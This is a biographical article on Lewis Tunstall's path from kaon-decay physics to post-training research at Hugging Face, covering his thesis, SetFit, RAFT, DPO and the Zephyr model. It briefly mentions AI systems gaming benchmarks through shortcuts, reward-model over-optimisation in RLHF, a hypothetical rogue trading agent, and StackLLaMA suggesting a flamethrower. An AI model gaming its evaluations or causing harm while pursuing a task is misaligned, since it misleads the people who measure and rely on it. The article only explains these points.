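# Lewis Tunstall: from theoretical physics to post-training research at Hugging Face

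## Particle physics and the move to data science, 2006 to 2020

Lewis Tunstall is an Australian machine learning researcher who leads the post-training team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open-source AI software. He was a theoretical physicist until about 2017, and other physicists still use and debate the main idea of his doctoral thesis.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, which also lets it generate text. Developers first train it on large amounts of text to produce a base model, which can continue a passage but has not yet learned to act as an assistant. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Post-training is a broader term for all the training that turns a base model into a useful assistant or reasoner. An open recipe is a published set of code, data and settings that others can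 use to repeat a training run. Tunstall's current job is, roughly, to write such recipes.

### Adelaide, Berkeley and Bern

Tunstall grew up in north-west Tasmania, according to his personal website. A copy of his CV on Stackforce, a recruitment site, lists the start of his bachelor's degree at the University of Adelaide in 2006, an honours year in 2008 and the start of his doctorate in 2009. Copied CVs can contain errors, so dates found only in this copy are approximate.

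In his doctoral thesis, *Chiral-Scale Perturbation Theory About an Infrared Fixed Point* (2013), Tunstall thanks one undergraduate mentor whose enthusiasm led him to switch careers to physics. He thanks another for seeing early on that he was "not cut out to be an astrophysicist" and steering him towards theory at Adelaide.

In March 2010 he became the first winner of the Fulbright South Australia Scholarship (University of Adelaide, *Adelaide graduates among Fulbright Scholars*, 2010). The scholarship took him to the University of California, Berkeley, to work on one of the few cases where predictions from the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, did not match experiment. His host was Mary K. Gaillard, who in 1974 had co-written an early calculation relevant to the problem.

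He finished his thesis under Rodney Crewther and Ross Young in June 2013, then moved to the University of Bern as a postdoctoral researcher. According to his CV, he was there from September 2013 to June 2017. His papers from those years list a Bern address, which confirms the location but not the exact months.

### The fixed point and the kaon puzzle

The problem concerns kaons, short-lived particles that contain a strange quark. A neutral kaon often decays into two pions, the lightest particles affected by the strong force. Physicists split the amplitude for this decay (the number whose square gives the rate) into two parts according to the pions' total isospin, which can be 0 or 2. Isospin is a label that treats up and down quarks as two states of one particle. Early calculations, including Gaillard's, suggested that the underlying couplings for the two cases differ by a factor of one to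 five. In experiments, the amplitudes differ by a factor of about 22, so the rates differ by a factor of nearly 500. Physicists call this imbalance the ΔI = 1/2 rule.

The explanation in the thesis starts with the strong force, which binds quarks together. The strength of this force, called its coupling, is small at high energy and grows as the energy falls. Theorists can calculate the coupling at high energy, but the usual methods fail at low energy, and nobody knows for certain what happens there. The coupling might keep growing, but Tunstall and Crewther proposed that, for the three light quarks (up, down and strange), it settles at a constant value, called an "infrared fixed point".

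A constant coupling matters because it removes one of the two terms that break a symmetry of quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of the strong force. Without those terms, QCD would look the same at every length scale. One is proportional to β, the rate at which the coupling changes with energy, and the other to the quark masses. At the fixed point β is zero, so if the light quarks also had no mass, the equations would contain no preferred scale.

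Empty space would still have a preferred scale, because a background of quark–antiquark pairs fills it. When the equations have a symmetry that the vacuum lacks, a massless particle normally appears. The pions, kaons and eta, eight particles in all, arise this way from a different symmetry of QCD. Scale symmetry hidden in the same way would add a ninth, the dilaton. Because real quarks have small masses and the real coupling is slightly below its fixed value, the dilaton would be light but not massless.

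The f0(500), or sigma meson, was a candidate. It decays so fast that its mass is spread over a wide range, and for decades physicists disagreed about whether it existed. Precise analyses from 2006 onwards put its mass near 441 MeV, a little below the kaon's, and prompted Crewther and Tunstall to revisit an idea that Crewther, among others, had published in 1970, before QCD existed. They first set out the result in *Origin of ΔI=1/2 Rule for Kaon Decays* (2012).

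If the sigma is a dilaton, it explains the kaon puzzle because the weak force turns the kaon into a sigma, which then decays into two pions. The sigma has isospin 0, so this process contributes only to the larger of the two amplitudes.

The full calculation is in Crewther and Tunstall (2013), *ΔI=1/2 rule for kaon decays derived from QCD infrared fixed point*. They could have tuned the strength of the kaon–sigma link until the answer came out right. Instead they took it from other measurements, of two photons producing two pions and of kaons decaying into two photons. The contribution of the sigma to the decay is then

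|A| = |g(Kσ) × g(σππ) / (m_K² − m_σ²)| ≈ 0.34 keV,

where the two g's are the strengths of the kaon–sigma and sigma–pion links and the m's are masses. The measured isospin-0 amplitude is 0.33 keV. That looks better than it is. The kaon–sigma strength is good only to about 30 percent, which by itself would allow anything from 0.24 to 0.44 keV, and the authors call the estimate very rough because the sigma is so broad and so close to the kaon in mass. Still, it is the right size, and nothing in the method guaranteed that.

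Other physicists had already suggested that a particle like the sigma dominates the decay. Treating that particle as a dilaton matters because of how theorists calculate at low energy. They use an expansion, a leading term followed by corrections, and with three light quarks each correction should be at most about 30 percent of the term before it. An ordinary sigma enters as a correction, which would have to be about 22 times the leading term to fit the data, making the expansion useless. A dilaton avoids this problem because it belongs in the leading term.

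The theory depends on a fixed point that was, and still is, hypothetical. Crewther and Tunstall called the theoretical evidence for and against it "inconclusive". They also admitted that their theory does not fix the standard expansion's failure to describe the decays of hyperons, which are heavier relatives of the proton that contain strange quarks.

### How physicists received it

Matsuzaki and Yamawaki, who were building a similar theory for the Higgs boson, raised an early objection. They acknowledged the work but did not believe it applied to QCD. Their argument relied on a formula for β, which Crewther and Tunstall replied is reliable only at high energy. Two years later, in *Status of Chiral-Scale Perturbation Theory* (2015), Crewther and Tunstall conceded that the absence of the fixed point had so far been "the generally accepted view". They also corrected a factor of 2 in their formula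 for the kaon–sigma link. The correction does not affect the comparison above, because the number there came from data, not from that formula.

The same paper proposed a test using lattice QCD, which simulates the strong force on a computer using a grid of points in space and time. Simulating a kaon turning into a single pion would measure the direct part of the decay without any contribution from the sigma. If the direct part turned out to be unnaturally large, it would account for most of what the dilaton was meant to explain.

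Abbott, Blum and colleagues ran a large simulation of the complete decay in *Direct CP violation and the ΔI=1/2 rule in K→ππ decay* (2020). They obtained a ratio of 19.9, with a statistical error of 2.3 and a systematic error of 4.4, against a measured 22.45, and concluded that the rule originates in the Standard Model. Their result means that a dilaton is not needed to explain the ratio, but it does not rule one out. A fixed point would be a property of QCD itself, and Crewther and Tunstall had already noted in 2015 that a simulation of the two-pion decay cannot separate the sigma's contribution from the direct one.

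Interest in the idea has, if anything, grown since Tunstall left the field. Zwicky (2023), in *QCD with an Infrared Fixed Point and a Dilaton*, developed a version of it. Stegeman and Zwicky (2025), in *Gravitational D-Form Factor*, compared this version with lattice data on how energy and momentum are distributed inside protons, neutrons and pions. A dilaton should contribute a definite amount to these distributions, and the fitted amount was compatible with the prediction. *Gluon Gravitational D-Form Factor* (2025) extended the comparison to two heavier kinds of particle and again found agreement within the errors. Fischbacher and Zwicky (2026), in *The Skyrme-Dilaton and Nucleon Observables*, added a dilaton sigma to an old model of the proton and neutron and got a much better fit to their measured properties.

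These checks test whether the sigma behaves like a dilaton, but they do not establish that the fixed point exists. Zwicky contributed to much of the work. Ma (2026), in *Manifestation of scale symmetry in nuclear medium*, builds a theory of dense nuclear matter on what he calls the "Crewther-Tunstall infrared fixed point" and says that its existence in QCD is not yet confirmed.

Supporters also disagree with one another. Ma cites estimates that put the slope of β at the fixed point between about 1 and 3.5, while Zwicky derives a slope of exactly zero. Zwicky also regards it as unsettled whether the dilaton would be massless if the quarks were, which is a bigger problem for the kaon result because Crewther and Tunstall's argument requires a massless dilaton in that case.

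Tunstall's later physics research dealt with the Higgs boson and dark matter. *Crawling technicolor* (2018), which he wrote with Catà and Crewther, applied the fixed-point idea to a hypothetical new strong force, with the Higgs boson as its dilaton. *Light stops, blind spots, and isospin violation in the MSSM* (2015), which he wrote with collaborators including Crivellin and Hoferichter, worked out how dark matter particles would scatter off atomic nuclei in supersymmetric theories, and when experiments would be nearly unable to detect them.

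### A hundred lines of TensorFlow

On the podcast Learning from Machine Learning, Tunstall described how he came to leave physics. Experiments at the Large Hadron Collider produce enormous numbers of collisions, and the hard part is finding the few that show signs of something new. Some of his colleagues had spent years writing algorithms for this. Near the end of his job in Bern, while he was wondering whether to stay in academia, a friend showed him about a hundred lines of code in TensorFlow, Google's software library for neural networks. He recalled that it "just crushed" some twenty years of earlier work on various benchmarks. He thinks he would probably still be doing physics if he had never seen it.

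He started learning Python more or less the next day, in 2015 or 2016 by his recollection, when he was about 28. He progressed slowly at first because he tried to read the documentation from the beginning. He got hooked when he and a couple of physicist friends entered a contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. Jeremy Howard's free online course, fast.ai, made a bigger difference. It has students train a working image model in the first lesson and teaches the theory later.

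In the same interview, Tunstall says he had "never really programmed before". Fortran in an undergraduate course had put him off so badly that he wrote no code for almost ten years, and he thought the interesting problems were those solved with pen and paper.

The published record does not fit the podcast account of a decade without code very well. SOFTSUSY is a program that calculates the masses of the particles that supersymmetric theories predict, and *Next-to-Minimal SOFTSUSY* (2013) describes an extension of it to a larger class of theories. Tunstall is one of the paper's five authors, as the reference list of *The Calculation of Sparticle and Higgs Decays* (2017) confirms, but the names are in alphabetical order, so they don't show who wrote what. According to his CV, he developed a "major extension" to the package at Adelaide in 2012, which falls within that decade. Perhaps he supplied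 mostly physics and others did most of the programming, or perhaps the podcast account leaves out some detail. Either way, it is safer to conclude that he had hardly programmed in Python or for machine learning than that he had hardly programmed at all.

### Data science in Switzerland

Tunstall stayed in Switzerland and went into industry. According to his CV, he was lead data scientist at SPOUD, a start-up that helps companies find and move their data, from September 2017 to June 2019. He then worked as a machine learning engineer at L2F, a Lausanne firm, from September 2019 to May 2020, and as a senior data scientist at the telecoms company Swisscom for the second half of 2020. Two publications provide stronger evidence for the first two jobs.

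The earlier paper, *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Seasonal Time Series* (von Werra, Tunstall and Hofer, 2019), is two pages long and appeared at the Swiss Conference on Data Science in Bern that June. The CV describes the practical problem as spotting failing components in a large network of business software. Activity in such a network rises and falls with the working day, so a reading that is normal at noon may indicate a fault at midnight, and a fixed alarm threshold does not work. The method is unsupervised, meaning it learns what is normal without anyone first labelling past failures. Tunstall's website links the algorithm to the insurer Swiss Mobiliar, presumably a SPOUD customer. The lead author, Leandro von Werra, later wrote a book with Tunstall.

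The L2F work is easier to inspect because it is open source. Topological data analysis describes the shape of a dataset, for example by linking points within a growing distance of one another and recording which clusters, loops and holes last longest. The methods had proved useful in research on problems from porous materials to breast cancer, but most of the software was hard for non-specialists to use. Tauzin, Lupo and colleagues (2020) presented *giotto-tda*, a free Python library that packages the methods to work with scikit-learn, the standard toolkit for everyday machine learning. Users can turn time series, images or graphs into topological features and pass them to an ordinary classifier.

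Tunstall is third of the nine authors, with L2F as his affiliation, and his website says he developed and maintained the library. The paper describes giotto-tda as the most comprehensive Python library of its kind, though its comparison table shows that a rival library, GUDHI, offered several constructions that giotto-tda lacked. The project was also small compared with what came later, with about 350 downloads a month from the Python Package Index.

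According to his CV, he also led five engineers at L2F building a tool for training image models without writing code, and in spring 2020 he went back to Bern's physics institute to teach the course "Practical Machine Learning for Physicists".

The only detailed account of the Swisscom job is in Tunstall's CV. He adapted a multilingual transformer (the neural network design behind nearly all current language models) to send customer support tickets to the right team. He says this improved accuracy by more than 10 percent and was projected to save over 300,000 Swiss francs a year. The software he used included Transformers, an open-source library from Hugging Face.

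## The transformers book, Hugging Face and SetFit, 2018 to 2022

Tunstall first used Hugging Face's Transformers library in 2018, when it was a couple of scripts called pytorch-pretrained-bert. By the dates on his CV, he was then at SPOUD, working mostly with tables and time series. On the podcast Learning from Machine Learning, he recalled going to a talk by Jakob Uszkoreit, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, at the Applied Machine Learning Days, a yearly Swiss conference. He said it was only a side session, but people were sitting on the floor and queuing outside.

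The start-up had taken on a project that required a model to find the passage in clinical notes that answered a given question. Tunstall usually began with the simplest method that might work, but no simple method did well here. The transformer gave impressive results, but he had no idea why.

Tunstall could not make sense of the main diagram in the original transformer paper. Jay Alammar's blog posts explained the concepts, and Sasha Rush's "annotated transformer" rebuilt the paper almost line by line in code. Tunstall wanted something in between that would explain what his question-answering model was doing. He had learned as a physicist that teaching a subject forces you to understand it, so he suggested writing a book with Leandro von Werra, his colleague and earlier co-author, who pointed out that they didn't really know anything about transformers.

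Tunstall and von Werra sent a cold email to Thomas Wolf, one of Hugging Face's founders, to check that the company was not already writing its own book. Wolf answered within a day or two, liked their draft chapters and became the third author. The three had worked together for six or seven months when Hugging Face raised its Series B funding and hired Tunstall and von Werra. In April 2022 Tunstall told Muller (2022), in *Machine Learning Experts*, that he had been there for about nine months, which puts his start in the summer of 2021.

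### What the book teaches

*Natural Language Processing with Transformers, Revised Edition* (Tunstall, von Werra and Wolf, 2022) teaches practice before theory, much like the fast.ai course that had helped Tunstall. Readers train a model to sort tweets by emotion in chapter 2, then examine the parts of the transformer in chapter 3. The next four chapters cover finding names in several languages, generating text, summarising and answering questions. Chapter 8 makes models smaller and faster, partly through distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Chapter 9 covers what to do with few or no labelled examples. The book's code is public in *Transformers Notebooks* and can be run in a browser.

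Chapter 10, the second to last, turns from too little data to too much. Wolf, who wanted to train a language model from scratch, wrote it. O'Reilly's *Training Transformers from Scratch* describes how readers gather a very large collection of Python code, build a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into the units a model reads) and train on several graphics processors at once. The resulting model, CodeParrot, completes code as GitHub Copilot does. Its small version has 110 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, according to Hugging Face's *CodeParrot*. The last chapter looks ahead to larger models and to images and speech.

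The revised edition of May 2022 corrected some errors, but its main change was the addition of colour, which many of the figures depend on. O'Reilly had at first refused to use colour and agreed only after many readers asked for it. DataTalks.Club's *Lewis Tunstall* calls the book a "go-to guide", and the host of Learning from Machine Learning introduced it as a best-seller. Both were promoting Tunstall at the time, so their descriptions are weak evidence of how widely people read the book.

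The revised edition came out six months before ChatGPT, and the book is dated mainly by its omissions. It has no chapter on turning a base model into an assistant, and about a page on prompting a model with a few examples. Most chapters show how to train a separate model for each task, where a developer today would often give one assistant different instructions. On the book's page, O'Reilly now also recommends *Hands-On Large Language Models*, whose first author is Alammar, the blogger Tunstall had learned from.

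The advice to begin with something simple has lasted better. Chapter 9 starts with naive Bayes, a classifier that works from word counts. In *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, Sada (2026) compared a version of it with language models of 27 billion to a trillion parameters. On sorting news by topic, naive Bayes scored 89.1 percent, compared with 89.0 for a 27-billion-parameter model and 84.8 for a 397-billion-parameter one. Naive Bayes needed roughly 10,000 labelled examples to catch up, though, while the language models needed none. On Amazon reviews, a language model scored 98.0 percent and naive Bayes 88.2, but Sada warns that the reviews may have been in such models' training data.

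### Measuring models, and RAFT

Tunstall spent much of his first year at Hugging Face making transformers usable in business. He wrote tools to convert models into ONNX, a format that lets them run faster on different hardware, and worked on the company's free online course. He also worked on evaluation, and told Muller that models often score well on a benchmark by taking shortcuts, without being good at what it is meant to measure. When Muller asked whether people should fear AI taking over the world, Tunstall answered "Maybe". He called military uses a big risk, and said he worried less about the Terminator than about a rogue agent on the stock market bankrupting everyone.

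One of the evaluation projects was with Ought, the research group behind the AI research assistant Elicit. Ought had noticed a problem with tests of few-shot learning, the ability to learn a task from a handful of examples. Researchers would put a few examples in a prompt and count how often the model answered correctly. But on many benchmarks they also had the test answers or a large extra set of labelled data. They could try dozens of prompt wordings and report the best score as few-shot, when in effect they had used hundreds of labels to choose the wording.

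*RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021) made this much harder. It contains eleven tasks that people would otherwise pay research assistants to do, such as spotting reports of drug side effects, flagging unfair clauses in terms of service and sorting bank customers' queries into 77 categories. For each task, entrants get 50 randomly chosen labelled examples and a larger unlabelled test set. They upload their predictions to a leaderboard hosted by Hugging Face, which scores them once a week against the hidden answers. Entrants can still tune a prompt, but only on those 50 examples, and weekly scoring limits what they can learn from repeated submissions. Tunstall compares the arrangement to a Kaggle contest.

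It is imperfect because the answers to nine of the eleven tasks are public, and the organisers could only discourage people from looking for them.

In the first results, GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, scored 62.7, against a human baseline of 73.5 set by non-expert crowd workers. GPT-3 trailed the crowd workers most on the bank queries, where 50 examples could not cover all 77 classes. It beat them at recognising when a court overrules a precedent and at picking out papers on AI safety, two tasks that need specialist knowledge.

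Neel Alex and Eli Lifland of Ought share first authorship. Tunstall is third of twelve authors, and Abhishek Thakur was also from Hugging Face. Tunstall's job then included helping partners host benchmarks, which suggests that he worked mainly on the submission and scoring system.

### How SetFit works

In May 2022, T-Few became the first method to beat the crowd workers' score on RAFT, reaching 75.8. Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*. They added a small set of parameters to an 11-billion-parameter model to rescale its internal signals, and trained only those. But T-Few needed a large machine and hand-written prompts for every task.

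SetFit was an attempt to do without both. Tunstall says it began when Moshe Wasserblat of Intel announced on LinkedIn that he had an algorithm near the top of RAFT. Wasserblat knew Nils Reimers of Sentence Transformers, the software SetFit builds on, and a collaboration followed. *Efficient Few-Shot Learning Without Prompts* (2022) has seven authors: Tunstall and Unso Eun Seo Jo from Hugging Face, Reimers from the AI company Cohere, Luke Bates from the Technical University of Darmstadt, and Wasserblat, Daniel Korat and Oren Pereg from Intel. Tunstall is listed first, which in this field usually marks the largest share of the work. But Schmid's *Outperform OpenAI GPT-3 with SetFit for text-classification* describes the research as led by Intel and the Darmstadt lab. Most likely, the original idea was Intel's and Tunstall had a leading part in turning it into a tested method and a paper.

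A sentence transformer turns a sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. But which sentences count as similar depends on the task. In an example from Hugging Face's *Sentence Transformers Finetuning (SetFit)*, "He biked to work" is closer to a sentence about driving to work than to one about cycling to a beach party. For sorting sentences by mode of transport, the two cycling sentences should be closer together.

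SetFit fixes this with contrastive fine-tuning. It forms pairs of labelled sentences and gives each pair a target y, which is 1 if both sentences belong to the same class and 0 if they don't. Training then adjusts the model to reduce

(cos(u, v) − y)²,

where u and v are the two embeddings and cos(u, v) measures how closely they point in the same direction. Sentences of one class move together and sentences of different classes move apart.

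Training on pairs of sentences turns a few labeled examples into many. With two classes of 8 sentences each, each class yields 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs, so there are 56 same-class pairs. Pairing every sentence in one class with every sentence in the other adds 8 × 8 = 64, for a total of 120 distinct pairs. (Hugging Face's guide gives 92 because it leaves out the second class's 28.) The 2022 experiments used a random sample of pairs. The current default, described in Hugging Face's *SetFit Sampling Strategies*, uses every pair and repeats some of the rarer kind until there are as many same-class pairs as different-class pairs, which would give 128 here.

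In the last step, the tuned model converts the 16 original sentences into embeddings, and logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier much older than transformers, learns to separate the classes. To label a new sentence, SetFit computes its embedding and passes it to that classifier, so users don't have to write a prompt.

### What the tests showed

The table gives F1 scores from the RAFT leaderboard in September 2022. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms, although the SetFit and T-Few papers call these scores accuracy. The costs are for renting a cloud machine for one training run with 8 examples per class, measured on other datasets.

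| Method | RAFT score | Parameters | Cost of one training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Few | 75.8 | 11 billion | $1.05 |
| Crowd workers | 73.5 | – | – |
| SetFit (larger model) | 71.3 | 355 million | not reported |
| SetFit (smaller model) | 66.9 | 110 million | $0.025 |
| GPT-3 | 62.7 | 175 billion | none, prompts only |

SetFit clearly beat GPT-3 despite being a tiny fraction of its size. It scored below T-Few and, on average, below the crowd workers, though its larger version beat the workers on 7 of the 11 tasks. The smaller version trained in about 30 seconds.

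The comparison on other datasets looks closer than it was. In a later version of the paper for a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, Tunstall and colleagues reported averages over five datasets. T-Few led by 64.7 to 62.3 with 8 examples per class, and SetFit led by 75.3 to 73.4 with 64. Much of SetFit's showing came from one dataset, which asks whether a product review describes something that did not happen. SetFit did far better than T-Few on it, though its results with 8 examples varied a lot between runs. On the other four datasets, T-Few averages about 74 to SetFit's 68 with 8 examples, and 80 to 79 with 64. SetFit's main advantage was that it came fairly close to T-Few for about a fortieth of the cost.

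The workshop version also tested how much the contrastive step adds. With 8 examples per class, the same classifier averaged 57.6 on untuned embeddings, against 62.3 for full SetFit. With 64 examples, the averages were 67.0 and 75.3. Ordinary fine-tuning of a model three times larger scored 43.0 with 8 examples. So with very little data, most of the gain over ordinary fine-tuning came from starting with good sentence embeddings, and the contrastive step added a smaller amount.

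SetFit also worked in other languages. Given 8 examples of each star rating, it predicted the ratings of Amazon reviews in six languages with an average error of 0.87 stars, compared with 1.22 for ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 20,000 reviews was more accurate still, with an average error of 0.48 stars.

### Limits and later use

On the podcast in 2023, Tunstall said SetFit struggles when categories overlap, as news topics often do, and when there are very many of them. Users came with a hundred categories and sometimes only two examples for one of them, and SetFit helped, but perhaps not enough for real use. The team also never worked out how to label single words, such as the names in a document, which is where Tunstall thought labels were scarcest. A reviewer of the paper pointed out that ten tasks would mean maintaining ten models. Tunstall thought a shared model with small swappable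 parts might solve this.

Recent work suggests that overlap between classes is a bigger problem than the number of classes. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) uses SetFit to sort requests to AI agents so that earlier responses can be reused. With eight examples per class, SetFit scored 85.9 percent on a dataset with 150 varied classes, but only 77.9 percent on 77 closely related kinds of bank query. On an easier dataset with eight classes, it scored 91.1 percent, against about 79 percent for gpt-oss-20b, a small open language model given four examples per class. That is a good result for a model with 22 million parameters, but it is little evidence of how SetFit would compare with the best current language models. In a 2025 master's thesis at the University of Turku, Salmela tested SetFit on Finnish texts and found it promising for choosing one category out of several, though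 its results were below the best published ones.

Newer results also raise doubts about when the contrastive step is worth the effort. In the 2022 tests, its benefit grew with the number of examples. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026) reports the opposite on two datasets with many classes. SetFit beat a carefully tuned classifier on untuned embeddings with 2 examples per class, then fell behind as the number rose. The two studies used different datasets and took different care over the simpler method, so their results may not conflict. Still, anyone with more than a few labels per class should probably try the plain classifier first, since it needs no fine-tuning.

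## Preference training and Zephyr, 2023 to 2024

After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Tunstall's work moved from small classifiers such as SetFit to chat assistants. On Learning from Machine Learning in 2023, he said that open-source developers had published thousands of models fine-tuned on instructions, which learn by imitating example answers. Very few had trained a model on preferences, meaning judgements about which of two answers is better. He said this was partly because preference data was expensive to collect. The usual algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), also needed much more computing power than ordinary fine-tuning and was unstable unless its settings were right.

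PPO is one stage of a longer procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI had developed in the years before ChatGPT. Developers first fine-tune a base model on example answers. The model then writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people pick the better one. The developers use those choices to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers. In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the language model to score higher. Tunstall used the video game Pong to explain the main danger, which is that a program that optimises too hard in one direction may end up always moving left. The reward model's scores are reliable only for answers like those it was trained on, so RLHF penalises the language model for drifting far from its starting point.

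### TRL and the H4 team

Hugging Face already had software for this. Some years earlier, von Werra had started a side project, TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning), to reproduce an OpenAI paper on learning from human preferences in PyTorch, a more popular programming library than the one OpenAI had used. Tunstall recalled asking why anyone would bother, since reinforcement learning was horrible and didn't work. Wolf reacted similarly when von Werra joined the company and wanted to continue the project. The library's early example trained a model to write more positive film reviews, and then the project lay dormant for about two years. After ChatGPT came out, open-source developers wanted to know how to train models the same way, and TRL quickly became popular.

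By the time of the podcast, two small teams at Hugging Face were working on RLHF, and Tunstall belonged to both. One developed TRL, and his job was to make it work for models as large as the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which have to be spread over many processors. The other had been running thousands of experiments to find stable recipes for popular open models. Tunstall published these results with a team called H4, which describes its aim on its Hugging Face page as making language models "helpful, honest, harmless, and huggy".

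An early trial showed how preference training can go wrong. Hugging Face had trained a model called StackLLaMA on questions and answers from Stack Exchange. When someone asked it how to get rid of a llama on the lawn, it recommended a flamethrower. Tunstall and his colleagues suspected the answer came from a section of Stack Exchange about Dungeons & Dragons.

### How DPO works

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the quantity that RLHF tries to make as large as possible, on average, over prompts x and answers y:

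r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here r is the reward, π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀ is the same probability for the starting model. β sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from the starting model.

Mathematicians already knew what the best model for this goal looks like. It takes each answer's starting probability, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues turned this equation around to give the reward in terms of the model:

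r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is the rescaling factor. To compute it exactly, one would have to add up every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, and the standard model of human preferences depends only on the difference between two answers' rewards. When one reward is subtracted from the other, Z(x) disappears. That leaves a loss, the number that training tries to reduce, which contains nothing except the two language models:

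loss = −log σ(β [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

The chosen answer is y⁺, the rejected one is y⁻, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose β is 0.1, and partway through training the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. The model is then about 7 times as likely to give the chosen answer as it was at the start of training, and about a twentieth as likely to give the rejected one. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, σ(0.5) is about 0.62, and the loss is about 0.47. At the start, both log-ratios are zero, so the loss is 0.69.

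Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, by an amount that depends on how wrong the model still is about the pair. In the example, the weight on the step is 0.38, down from 0.5 at the start, and it would be 0.62 if the margin were −0.5. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make a model degenerate. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising text and answering single questions.

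### How the team built Zephyr

On the podcast, Tunstall mentioned DPO as one of several "exciting techniques" the team was exploring. In October 2023, DPO became the basis of the team's best-known model. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) turned Mistral 7B, an open base model with 7 billion parameters, into a chat assistant without collecting any human judgements. The paper lists Tunstall and Edward Beeching first among its fourteen authors, as equal contributors.

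The team began with ordinary fine-tuning on UltraChat, a collection of 1.47 million dialogues written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. After training on all of it, the model miscapitalized words and opened its answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitalization and filtered out the unhelpful replies, which left about 200,000 dialogues.

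The team took its preference data from UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with four answers written by various language models. GPT-4 had rated every answer for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The team used the highest-rated answer as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three, because always using the worst answer would have made the comparisons too easy.

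They then ran DPO with β = 0.1, going through the data three times. DPO trained Zephyr on existing answers, whereas PPO would have required it to generate new ones during training. A typical run took two to four hours on 16 A100 graphics processors. That is more computing power than a hobbyist has at home, but very little compared with what the large laboratories were using.

### What the tests showed

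On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores a model's answers to questions and follow-up questions on a scale of 1 to 10, Zephyr scored 7.34 and Llama 2 Chat 70B scored 6.86. Llama was ten times the size, and Meta had trained it with RLHF on a large amount of human feedback. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answer to one from an older OpenAI model, Llama led by 92.66 percent to 90.60 percent. Each of those figures has a standard error of about one point, so the gap could be chance. GPT-4 itself scored 8.99 on MT-Bench and 95.28 percent on AlpacaEval.

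The team also trained versions of the model with parts of the recipe missing. In these experiments, each training stage made only one pass through its data, so the full recipe scored lower than the released model.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.76 |
| Fine-tuning on UltraChat only | 6.64 | 85.65 |
| The same, then fine-tuning on GPT-4's favourite answers | 6.19 | 78.54 |
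| Fine-tuning on UltraChat, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.07 |

Without fine-tuning first, the model did not properly learn the format of a conversation, and filled its answers with the markers that separate one speaker from the next. The third row is the most informative, because that model was also trained on the answers GPT-4 rated highest, but only as examples to imitate, and it got worse. So the improvement came from comparing good answers with weaker ones. Tunstall and colleagues describe DPO as giving a large increase on both benchmarks, which is fair for MT-Bench but not for AlpacaEval, where the difference of 0.4 points is well within the error.

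After a single pass of DPO, the model had nearly memorised its training pairs, which is normally a sign that training has gone on too long. Yet its chat scores kept improving, which puzzled the team. According to the training log on Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta* model card, the final loss on the evaluation pairs was 0.75, worse than the 0.69 of a model that has learned nothing. Zephyr still ranked 78 percent of those pairs correctly, but it was very confident about the ones it got wrong.

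The log also shows the chosen answers becoming less likely. Their average log-ratio fell to about −45, while that of the rejected answers fell to about −83. The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on the gap between the two. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* treats this as a general weakness of DPO, which tends to push its implied rewards towards infinity. In bad cases, the probability of the preferred answers can drop to zero. Zephyr evidently stopped well short of that, since it could still hold a conversation.

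### Objections

GPT-4 rated the answers used to train Zephyr and also scored Zephyr on the benchmarks. Tunstall and colleagues call its use as a judge their main limitation, because GPT-4 is known to favour models distilled from it, as well as long answers that may be wrong. They defend the benchmarks by pointing out that the scores correlate closely with human ratings. This is a weaker defence of the comparison with Llama 2 Chat that made Zephyr well known, because Llama 2 Chat was trained on human preferences and Zephyr on GPT-4's ratings.

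Multiple-choice tests offer a partial check because GPT-4 does not grade them. Zephyr beat the other 7-billion-parameter models on all four that the team used. It trailed Llama 2 Chat 70B on three, including MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where it scored 61.4 to the larger model's 69.8. It was also weak at mathematics, solving only 13 percent of the school-level problems in GSM8K. Zephyr was probably the best open chatbot of its size at the time, and was pleasant enough to talk to that GPT-4 rated it level with a much larger model, despite its lower score on knowledge.

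Tunstall knew that high test scores did not guarantee good chat quality. On the podcast he described a model from another group that was excellent on academic benchmarks and "atrocious" in conversation. His team kept a few trick questions for informal checks, such as how many helicopters a person can eat in one sitting. Before DPO, Zephyr's answer discussed the difficulty of digesting an "adult-sized helicopter", while afterwards it began with "Zero". The team acknowledged in the paper that it had hand-picked this example.

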